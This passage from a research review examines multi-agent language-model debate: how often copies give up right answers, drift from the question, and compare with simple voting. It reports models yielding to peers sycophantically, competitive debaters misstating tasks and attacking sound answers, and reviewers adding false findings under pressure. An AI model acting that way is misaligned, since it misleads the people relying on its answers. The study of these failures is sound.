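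Including a weak model did not always reduce accuracy. One GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas gained 3.0 points on exam questions and 4.4 on mathematics, and the group with one of each model also gained on both. In the worst cases, most of the loss came from voting with weaker models, and debate added to it. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6 percent on exam questions on its own, 65.8 when it voted with two Mistrals, and 58.8 when it debated with them before voting.

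Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and overall more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some models that had kept a right answer through the first round gave it up in the second. Models were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member shared it, and less likely as more members agreed with it. The rate also varied by model and task. On mathematics, Llama gave up right answers far more often than either the strongest model or the weakest.

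That may be conformity, or the model may have been unsure of its answer from the start, since a question that only one model gets right is probably hard. The experiment had no condition to separate these two causes, and Hao and colleagues showed that models drop many answers even when they reconsider them alone.

### Ten copies, with and without each other's answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) included such a condition in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds, and each copy answered independently in the first. Under debate, each copy then read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and short explanations before revising. Under self-correction, each copy got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy read explanations of unrelated problems.

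The questions came from a grade-school math test with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and from difficult exam subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the percentage correct for a single first answer and for the ten copies' vote after the third round.

| Questions | Model | One copy | Self-correction | Unrelated explanations | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
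| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Exams | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Exams | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Exams | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, though the two Llama differences were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every copy read nine explanations.

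In the table, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics is more than twice as high with debate as with one copy, but the gain seems to have come from revising and voting. Qwen did slightly better without any peers than it did in debate, and better still after reading about problems unrelated to the question.

Under debate, the copies mostly followed the majority. On the exam questions, Qwen adopted the previous round's most common answer at a rate of 85.5 percent. By the end, an average of 90.1 percent of the copies agreed, but the answer they agreed on was right only 60.7 percent of the time. It took few peers to produce this effect: with two instead of nine, the adoption rate was still 77.2 percent. (Adopting the majority's answer is no fault when the majority is right, and the rate includes those cases.)

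The vote also missed right answers that some copies still gave. On mathematics, at least one Ministral copy ended with the right answer on 53.0 percent of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. The gaps on the exam questions, between 13.7 and 24.3 points, are harder to interpret because, with four options per question, ten random guesses would include the right answer 94 percent of the time.

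Ministral's mathematics results have a technical problem too. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies to 350 tokens. They raised the limit to 1,024 for the exam questions after 82 percent of Ministral's debate replies ran out of room and gave no usable answer, but they kept it at 350 for mathematics. They describe Ministral's apparent decline as largely an artefact of the limit. Qwen's results are better evidence, and its losses were smaller.

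Models can give up a right verdict even when they have been given the correct answer. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models to judge students' solutions against a reference answer. In one set-up, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated their verdicts using the Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt, which Srivastava and colleagues had designed to prevent this kind of switching. When the copies disagreed at the start, a copy with the right verdict gave it up in 35 to 40 percent of cases. Accuracy fell only from 87.81 percent for one copy to 87.04 percent for the debate, so either disagreements were rare or switches from wrong to right verdicts offset most of the harm. All seven standard-length debates in the study scored below their strongest member alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

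### A debate that corrected more than it spoiled

*CRAwDAD* had two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first, and the other read its explanation. If the second model agreed, the exchange ended. Otherwise, the first could defend or change its answer, and the second then gave the final reply.

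Debate raised accuracy from 84.16 to 89.41 percent when Qwen3 answered first, and from 78.03 to 87.45 percent when DeepSeek did. Even the 87.45 percent is higher than Qwen3's score alone. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The debate also corrected 577 wrong first answers for which the model had stated more than 90 percent confidence.

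In one example of a useful objection, the question was whether talent affects how hard students at elite institutions work. Talent and hard work both help students get in, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. DeepSeek answered yes because the correlation was large. Qwen3 pointed out that selecting only admitted students produces the correlation, since a less talented student needs to have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek then changed its answer to no, which is correct.

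DeepSeek was a less helpful critic than Qwen3. Of its 6,247 replies during debates, 1,412 were no longer than 100 characters, and some were only "yes" or "no". Only 11 of Qwen3's 5,986 replies were that short. Vamosi and Forkert suggest that disagreeing without giving reasons helps explain why DeepSeek persuaded Qwen3 less often than Qwen3 persuaded DeepSeek, even when DeepSeek was right.

### How both results can hold

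Flip rates can reconcile this gain with the losses in the other experiments. Rearranging the condition for a gain, b/h > p/(1 − p), gives a limit on the starting accuracy p:

p < b / (b + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. The table shows this value, calculated from the harmful-flip rates (h) and helpful-flip rates (b) that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured under debate, alongside the accuracy of individual copies after the last round. All figures are percentages.

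| Questions | Model | h | b | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy of copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13 | 14.4 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42 | 36.9 |
| Exams | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59 | 59.9 |
| Exams | Ministral-3-8B | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54 | 59.0 |
| Exams | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42 | 43.8 |

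In four of the six rows, the copies finished at or slightly above the break-even point, where further exchange at these rates would bring no net gain. For Qwen on mathematics, most flips were still helpful, yet debate did worse than self-correction. A favourable ratio of flips therefore shows only that debate is better than leaving the answers unchanged, not that the peers contributed anything.

In *CRAwDAD*, Qwen3 started at 84 percent accuracy, above every break-even point in the table. It gained 5.25 points, so the exchange must have corrected at least 33 percent of its wrong answers, or 44 percent if it also spoiled 2 percent of the right ones. For DeepSeek, the exchange must have corrected at least 43 percent, even if it spoiled no right answers. None of the small models came close to these rates.

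The design of the exchange probably helped in several ways. The models argued only when they disagreed, so they couldn't talk each other out of a right answer they shared, whereas all ten copies in the other experiment had to revise every answer. The questions were yes/no, so one side of any disagreement was always right. No model faced a majority. Many of the questions could be solved by a formal method, so a critic could name the faulty step. The models were also larger and trained to reason at length. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

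In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert also did not have either model reconsider its answer alone, the control that changed the conclusion for the small models. Some of the 5 to 9 points may therefore come from a second attempt. They tested only one pair of models, on questions published in 2023 that both models may have seen in training.

### What the debaters are trying to achieve

Instructions can also put pressure on models. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compare three goals for two models that debate before a judge. In *competitive* debate, each model tries to persuade the judge of an assigned position. In *consensus-seeking* debate, the models try to agree. Chen, Niu and colleagues propose the third type, *collaborative* debate (ColMAD), in which both models try to give the judge information it lacks.

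The theory starts with an ideal judge that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such a judge does not change its beliefs merely because a competitive debater objects, since the debater is instructed to attack the answer whether it is right or wrong.

Game theorists call messages that carry no information *babbling*. Debaters have no reason to be informative if the judge ignores them, and the judge has no reason to listen if they are uninformative. Chen and colleagues prove that competitive debate always allows this outcome, so in the worst case the judge does no better than it would alone. Debaters who seek consensus can also lose information by dropping a disagreement that would have changed the verdict. In the theory's version of collaborative debate, each message earns a reward based on how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the resulting ranking, collaborative debate comes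 first and competitive debate last, though ties are possible.

The ranking is uneven because it defines competitive debate by the worst outcome its incentives allow and the other two by the best. It also assumes that collaborative debaters are rewarded for being informative, but in practice they are only prompted to be. The theory assumes an ideal judge, who can ignore a useless debate, so it cannot explain why real competitive debates score below a single model. Chen and colleagues attribute those scores to real judges' willingness to believe false claims.

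The experiments are more persuasive on how debates go wrong. Six pairs of different models looked for errors in other models' responses and were scored on F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to finding every error. For four of the pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. The debaters misstated the task's requirements and attacked sound answers with phrases like "fundamentally flawed". Debaters seeking consensus repeated each other's arguments almost word for word. When one model was much stronger, it gave up correct verdicts to agree with the weaker one, and the pair's joint score ended up close to the average of the two models' individual scores.

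Collaborative debate was the only version that beat the better single model on average. The conference abstract of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* reports that it led by up to 10 percentage points over earlier debate methods, not over a single model. That figure fits poorly with the losses of 14 to 45 points, which would suggest a much larger lead over competitive debate.

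The change of goal may not have produced the gain. ColMAD also has debaters quote their evidence, uses a program to check that the quotes match the source, and asks each debater to look for weaknesses in its own claims. Checked quotes had already helped competitive debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

A request for consensus does not always suppress disagreement, either. The prompt in *CRAwDAD* asked the second model to reach a consensus with the first, and accuracy rose. But the prompt also told the second model to scrutinise the first model's solution and point out any flaws, which may have mattered more.

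### Hiding who wrote what

Choi and colleagues propose removing the labels, so that a model reads two answers without knowing which is its own. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, this reduced the difference between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024. The labels had therefore caused nearly all of the model's preference for its peer's answer.

This does not show that the model chose better answers. If copies of one model cannot tell which answer is theirs, they cannot favour it, so the difference should be near zero on average even if they choose at random. The original preference may not have reduced accuracy much, since two copies that always adopted each other's answers would swap them, leaving the number of right answers unchanged. Removing the labels helps only if the model then picks the right answer more often.

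The change needs only an edit to the prompt. It may work less well between models from different developers, because they might recognise their own style.

### Asking models to resist

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy between debating models. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary, models disagree less as a debate continues, and this decline correlates with a loss of accuracy. Reducing sycophancy might therefore help, but the correlation does not show how much accuracy this would recover.

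Wynn and colleagues tried to make models give up right answers less often by telling each one that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. Similar payments make people's answers to factual questions about politics less partisan. The models, however, gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, and an incentive to be right doesn't stop a model from switching when it mistakes a peer's bad argument for a good one.

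In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) leave the debating models unchanged and control what they read. After each round, their system measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained program then chooses which peers' answers each model receives next, and a second one adjusts the randomness of that model's reply. Both programs learn from whether the final answer is right. Wu, Song and colleagues report higher accuracy with fewer tokens. Unlike a change to the prompt, the method needs training questions with known answers.

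### Overturning the majority

After a debate, a right answer held by only a minority of the models can still be recovered from the final votes. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six tests. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5 percent). The majority vote was right on 74.3 percent of all questions. A perfect rule for when to side with the minority would have raised this to 84.3 percent, the maximum possible because no model finished with the right answer on the remaining questions.

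Always siding with the minority would have lost 19.2 points, so the rule has to be selective. He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how often models changed their positions, whether the minority introduced new arguments and how much support each side's reasoning received. Eight of the features were GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a net gain of 1.71 points.

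GPT-4o did worse when it judged the same debates directly. It recovered 70 right answers but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, for a net loss of 1.37 points. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. It may simply have been too willing to overrule the majority, since it intervened more than three times as often as the classifier.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose the threshold for each test that gave the best result on the same predictions they reported. With the best single threshold for all six tests, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier was most reliable on grade-school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right. On common-sense questions, the minority was right in nearly half of the split votes, but the classifier intervened only five times and was wrong twice.

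## How many rounds to allow

Each further round gives the models another chance to find an error, but also another chance to make a correct answer wrong. For example, after the first round of criticism, the answerer changes the program that should return the largest number in a list so that it starts from the first number instead of from 0. The old program returned 0 for an empty list, but the new one crashes because an empty list has no first number. A critic can catch this bug only by reading the revised program, so a second round is worth having.

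If the answerer fixes that too, a critic that must return something in the third round may complain about variable names or inputs that no user will ever supply, and the answerer may break the program by acting on the complaint. The growing amount of text about the program can also distract the models from the program itself. Repeated challenges may also make a model give up a correct answer. Some of the models that Wynn and colleagues tracked kept a right answer through the first round and abandoned it in the second.

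### Flip rates over several rounds

The table extends the earlier example over several rounds by applying the flip-rate formula once per round, with each round's resulting accuracy as the next round's starting accuracy. The example starts with 70 percent of answers right, a harmful-flip rate h of 0.05 and a helpful-flip rate b of 0.25. In the last column, pressure on the answerer raises h to 0.10 from the second round on.

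| Rounds | Accuracy, constant rates | Accuracy, h doubles after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.725 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 0.714 |

With constant rates, accuracy levels off at b/(b + h), the break-even accuracy. Each round closes 30 percent of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink from 4.0 points to 2.8 and then 2.0. In the last column, stopping after one round is best. But someone who compared only the first answers with those after ten rounds would still see a gain of about 1.5 points, and might conclude that ten rounds were a good idea.

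Constant rates are a simplification. The wrong answers that survive a round are probably harder to repair, which lowers b. If b fell to 0.10 after the first round and h stayed at 0.05, accuracy would drop from 0.740 to 0.729 without any added pressure. The right answers that survive may also be more secure, which would lower h. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each pair of models.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, derive diminishing returns in a different way. They describe a model's belief as weights on the possible answers, much as Choi and colleagues did. Each round adds weight for the peers' answers and for the model's own critique of what it has read. The expected change in the probability of the right answer is

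d / W

where W is the total weight after the round. The quantity d is the weight that the critique gives the right answer, minus what it would give if it only repeated the model's current belief. Suppose the total starts at 10, each round adds 5, and d is 1. The first three rounds then add 1/15, 1/20 and 1/25, or 6.7, 5.0 and 4.0 points. The critique is equally good each time, but it moves a belief that already has more behind it.

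If d is zero and the peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the model reading them, expected accuracy does not change, however many rounds the models talk. Later rounds can also be harmful, because the copies all read much the same text, so their errors become more correlated and a vote among them corrects fewer errors. In tests with five copies of a model on competition mathematics, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts.

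### Reviewing the same work twice

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a reviewer finds more errors if it can ask questions and then review the work again. Song used 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, the same material as in an earlier comparison of review in a fresh session with review in the same session. Claude Opus 4.6 played every role. It reviewed the work, wrote questions about it, answered them as the author in a separate session, and reviewed the work again in a new session.

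The second reviewer saw the questions and answers, the questions alone, or only the work. The table gives averages per piece of work, with the findings of both reviews pooled. A duplicate is a finding that matches an error already on the list.

| Procedure | Planted errors found | False positives | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3 |
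| Second review with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3 |
| Second review with the work only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3 |

(The F1 for one review is higher than the 28.6 that fresh-session review scored in that earlier comparison, because Song had improved the program that matches findings to planted errors.)

With the full exchange, false positives rose by 62 percent. The second review found an average of 0.37 more planted errors but added 3.24 false positives, or about nine for each real error, compared with about two in the first review. It found no further planted errors in half of the artifacts. The author's answers made no significant difference, which is not surprising, since the session that wrote them had access only to the work and the questions and so could add little information for the reviewer.

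Song blames pressure to produce findings once the discoverable errors are used up. That may be true of the reviewers that saw the earlier questions, but the second reviewer in the last row had no sign that anyone had gone before it. Adding two noisy lists together is enough to produce that row's result. Two unrelated reviews with 5.23 false positives each would give 10.46 in total, or somewhat fewer after removing overlap, and the pooled list had 9.70.

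The F1 scores also count duplicates as mistakes. A rough calculation from the averages that leaves duplicates out gives a single review 41 and the full exchange 37, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to about 4. How much the extra noise matters depends on how the list is used. Finding a few more real errors may be worth many false findings if a program can test each one, but probably not if an answerer acts on whatever it is told.

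Another problem in the pilot runs was that some reviewers began to review the conversation instead of the work. In one case, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers, for example by pointing out a type mismatch in a suggested fix. The objection was valid, but the fix was not part of the work under review. The prompt had encouraged this by including an instruction to verify the answers as well. With a new instruction to treat the answers only as reference, false positives fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. A third round, also tried in the pilot, lowered F1 from 27.0 to 21.6.

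The best result, an F1 of 39.3, came from running three separate single reviews and keeping only the findings that at least two of them shared. Pooling two separate reviews without a filter did worst, so the filter seems to matter more than the separation. The study has a single author, used only one model, and tested planted errors. A critic from another developer might add more in a second review.

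### Drift from the question

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied much longer exchanges. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert role, discussed problems from ten tasks for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn. The researchers scored each solution and called a fall in the score *problem drift*.

The first two columns of figures compare the solution after seven turns with the solution after one. The last column gives the share of drifting debates that later returned to their earlier score. All figures are percentages.

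| Task | Better | Worse | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| Algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| Common sense (WinoGrande) | 6.8 | 8.6 | 39.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 |
| Moral judgements (ETHICS) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1 | 11.8 | 44.7 |
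| Summarising (XSum) | 37.9 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5 | 69.5 | 19.8 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 |

On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better, though the margin was tiny for algebra and science. The high figures for writing tasks overstate the damage, because the score measures similarity to a reference text and a harmless change of wording can lower it slightly. Fewer debates got worse on the multiple-choice tasks, but each one that did went from a right answer to a wrong one.

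In 99 percent of cases, the copies first agreed within two turns, so they had nothing left to settle in most of the later discussion. They tended to keep making small changes anyway, and some of these did harm. Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problem was a lack of progress (60 excerpts), followed by poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity (43), which included overanalysis and insignificant changes. The experts found none of the listed errors in 29 excerpts, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the discussion had visibly moved away from the question.

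Becker and colleagues also had a model check for drift without access to the right answers. Only 15 percent of its alarms were correct. Redoing each flagged turn cut the average loss over seven turns from 4.65 points to 2.59, which was still worse than stopping after the first turn.

### When the longer argument wins

Liu and colleagues give an example of drift in a task from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The task was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. In the first responses, one of the five copies found this expression but then answered 2, the coefficient of k, which the task had not asked for. After a round of debate, another copy opened its solution with the question "What is the coefficient of k?", as if that had been the problem. By the second round, more copies had moved to the wrong answer.

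The wrong solutions were much longer than the right ones. The averages reported with this case are 7,121 tokens for wrong answers and 2,227 for right ones at the start, and 5,826 and 3,412 after four rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that long wrong solutions dominate the text that every copy reads. This is plausible and fits the preference for longer explanations that Srivastava and colleagues observed. But models also write more about problems they find hard, so the difference doesn't prove that length made the models change their answers.

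Flip rates offer a more ordinary explanation for part of the loss on MATH500. When copies of Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained for debate, debated for one round, 7.5 percent of all their answers went from right to wrong and 5.8 percent went from wrong to right. In a separate test, the model alone got about 83 percent right, which makes h about 0.09 and b about 0.34. The break-even accuracy is then 79 percent, and the model started above it. On a harder competition test, where it started at 72 percent, the model gained, with 3.5 percent of answers going from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right.

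Training can change these rates. Liu and colleagues trained the model both to answer problems and to resolve conflicts between two of its own solutions. Averaged over four tests, the share of answers spoiled in one round fell from 3.3 to 2.2 percent, and the share repaired rose from 5.3 to 9.4 percent. The copies that lost track of the algebra problem had received this training, so the training reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

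### Choosing a fixed cap

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) notes that all the earlier debate methods it reviews do this. A cap limits computation and drift, but the right number depends on the task. In Elasky and colleagues' judged debates, removing everything after the critic's first message changed few verdicts in the pairings that had improved. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where models debated whether documents were relevant to a search, found that going past two rounds pushed the ambiguous cases towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

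Other tasks benefit from a longer exchange. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 difficult science questions. Accuracy improved mostly between the first and fourth rounds, and little after that. Fifty questions are too few to determine the best number of rounds precisely, but the result is a reason not to assume that one round is always enough.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, propose a statistical test for when to stop. Seven copies of a model judge each item in a set, read each other's judgements and judge again, for up to ten rounds. After every round, the method does the following:

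1. It counts how many of the seven copies are right on each item.
2. It fits a curve to those counts, built from two overlapping distributions so that it can have one peak where most copies are right and another where most are wrong.
3. It measures the largest gap between this round's cumulative curve and the last one's (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).
4. It stops once that gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds running.

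Across 22 combinations of model and test, the debates stopped after two to eight rounds, averaging about five instead of the full ten. Accuracy was never more than about 1 point below that of the ten-round debates.

A fixed limit of three rounds would have saved more rounds than the statistical stopping test. On six benchmarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stopping test used four to eight rounds, and the fixed three came within 0.03 to 0.61 points of its accuracy, differences well within the margins of error. Hu and colleagues say their method uses fewer rounds than the fixed three, but their own figures contradict this.

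A more basic limit is that the test can't show when to end a single exchange about a question with no known answer, because it requires knowing which copies are right and is applied to a whole set of items. It can help set the cap for a type of task, using a sample with known answers, but it is simpler to run several rounds on that sample and see where accuracy peaks.

### Stopping at agreement

Many systems stop as soon as the models agree. This saves rounds and avoids further discussion in which the only possible change is away from the shared answer. The danger is treating agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

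In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often debating models end up agreeing on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers three times. They ended up unanimously wrong on 469 (23.9 percent) of the 1,963 questions where they had first disagreed, compared with 117 (5.3 percent) of the 2,195 where they had agreed from the start.

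So agreement before the exchange was much better evidence of a right answer than agreement reached during it. One reason is that the disputed questions were harder. Another is that models that adopt each other's answers will agree whether or not anyone has found the error. By the end, the three models were unanimous on 97 percent of all questions, so unanimity could separate few right answers from wrong ones. When a system stopped at the first agreement, before the last round, its answers were right 94.9 percent of the time in mathematics but only 67.9 percent in law.

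Continuing the debate after the models agree does not solve the problem either. *Completing Missing Annotation* extended the debate to the fifth round in 651 cases where the models had agreed in the first. The rate of false agreement was 5.0 percent at the start and 5.1 percent at the end, so the models needed a check from outside the exchange.

More refined measures of agreement have the same weakness. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* applies a statistical test from clinical trial monitoring to a judge model's scores for how far the debaters agree. This may detect consensus more efficiently, but it still measures only agreement.

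### Stopping when nothing new appears

A better reason to end an exchange is that the last round added nothing new that anyone could check, such as a failing input, a faulty step, a source or a test result. If the critic only repeats that the answer is wrong, more rounds with that critic will give the decider almost no new information. The same rule can justify another round after the models agree, for instance when the answerer has just rewritten a program and nobody has run the new version.

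*HCP-MAD* (2026) automates a simple version for two models. If one answers A and the other B, and they then swap answers and swap back, the system ends their debate and passes the question to a further stage. This prevents some wasted rounds, but the check uses only the answers, so it could miss two models that keep their answers and repeat the same arguments.

Judging whether an argument is new is harder, and newness alone is a poor test. The second reviews in Song's experiment contained many new findings, but nine-tenths of them were false. An extra round should therefore require a claim that is both new and checkable. If the claim is easy to check, the system should check it before asking the models for more discussion.

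### Reaching the cap without agreement

If the models still disagree at the cap, a decider should first look for the specific point behind the disagreement and check it against the question, a source or a run of the program. In Carla's download problem, the answerer may hold to 120 minutes and the critic to 160. They disagree only about whether the download starts over, and one sentence in the question settles that. An extra round makes sense only if one of the models can supply a missing piece of evidence.

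If no check settles the matter, the safest course is to pass it to a person, along with the competing answers and where they differ. Wang and colleagues devised a way to choose which answers to pass on. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them across models. Using questions with known answers, it sets a threshold that the right option's average reaches about 95 percent of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option above that threshold. If one option remains, the system answers, and if several remain, a person chooses among them.

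This also catches many cases in which the models agree and are wrong. After the last round, the method kept more than one option in 81.9 percent of the unanimous wrong answers, but also in 31.9 percent of the unanimous right ones, which a person would have had to review unnecessarily. A much simpler rule, to act only if the top option's average probability is at least 0.95, did about as well, flagging 79.4 and 26.8 percent respectively. The longer method adds a list of candidates that is guaranteed to contain the right answer about 95 percent of the time. That rate is an average over similar questions, and the guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, not if the system stops as soon as one option remains.

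The amount of work left to people varies widely by subject. In mathematics, the last-round lists averaged 1.01 options, and almost every question could go through automatically. In law, they averaged 6.91 of the ten options, and a system that stopped as soon as a single option remained would have sent 94 percent of the questions to a person.

If the models still disagree and no person is available to decide, accepting the critic's answer would reward persistence. The system could instead mark the result as disputed and keep the original answer unless the answerer failed to refute a specific objection. That default suits an answerer with a better record than the critic on similar questions. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, giving no answer may be better than giving either model's.

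## Whether the exchange beats the same computation spent on one model

A debate can beat a single answer even if no model learns anything from the others. If three copies of a model each answer a question and then revise once, they produce six answers. Asking one model six times and taking the most common answer usually beats asking it once. A *compute-matched comparison* gives both methods the same number of model calls or tokens, so that extra sampling alone can't explain any difference in their results.

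### What a vote does without any exchange

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question three times, and each answer is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

That is 8.4 points better than one answer, and no copy has read anything that another copy wrote.

Voting on real samples helps less because a model that averages 70 percent does not have a 70 percent chance on every question. If it always gets the same 70 percent of questions right and always misses the rest, all three answers agree and voting leaves accuracy at 0.7. If its chance is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, voting raises accuracy only to 0.736. On a question where its chance is 0.3, voting lowers that chance to 0.216.

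*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports both small and large gains from voting. On questions in professional medicine, Qwen2.5-7B was right 78.7 percent of the time with one answer and 79.4 percent with a vote of five. If the five answers had been independent, the majority would have been right about 93 percent of the time. On arithmetic problems, voting raised the same model's accuracy from 81.4 to 99.0 percent, probably because wrong answers seldom match each other, so the right one can win with fewer than half the votes.

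### What to hold equal

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for making such comparisons, lists six resources that can differ: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. No experiment can match all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results. Song did this, choosing to match the number of review calls and giving each pair of reviewers two calls.

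A comparison can be informative even if the two methods didn't use exactly the same amount of the resource. It can show that an exchange helps only if the method without an exchange had at least as much of the resource. It can rule out a gain if that method did as well with no more of the resource than the exchange used.

Counting only calls flatters debate, because each copy also has to read what the others wrote. If K copies debate for T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, and each reads only the latest messages, they use as many tokens as

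KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples. Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. Three copies that answer and revise once make six calls, but if r is 0.5 they cost as much as nine samples. Five copies over three rounds make 15 calls and cost as much as 35.

### Debate against a vote on the same answers

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They also took a vote on the copies' first answers, before any exchange. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

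| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote uses only the answers a debate starts from, so it takes less computation than any debate in the table. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi finds that, averaged over the two models, the vote scored 7.6 points higher than a single answer, while two rounds of debate scored 4.5 points higher. The debate would therefore have looked successful if it had been compared only with a single answer.

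The averages make debate look worse than it was on most of the tests. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99.0 percent with a vote and 76.0 after two rounds of debate. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.4 percent with debate and 73.2 with a vote, while Llama still did better with a vote, at 69.7 percent against 67.2. Debate scored higher in six of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, so it is safer to conclude that it does not reliably beat a vote. With three copies of GPT-4, debate and a vote scored within a point of each other on four tests after one round. Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o reached the same majority accuracy whether they reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning.

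Some of the early evidence for debate may come from the rules used to extract the models' final answers. When Choi and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' extraction rules to Qwen's answers to grade-school math problems, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0. When they instead told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0.

### Why debate may leave expected accuracy unchanged

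Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of belief much like the one they used for labels. Each copy has a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, the copy reads every copy's latest answer, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy that gave it.

Suppose that five copies each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, which gives each a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. On average, three will be right and two will be wrong. Adding these answers to the weights gives 9 and 6, so the chance is still 60 percent. In a particular debate, the chance can rise to 10/15, or 67 percent, if four copies are right, or fall to 8/15, or 53 percent, if only two are. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, these changes cancel out.

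A process like this is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one, whatever has happened so far, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, debate does not raise any copy's chance of being right, on average.

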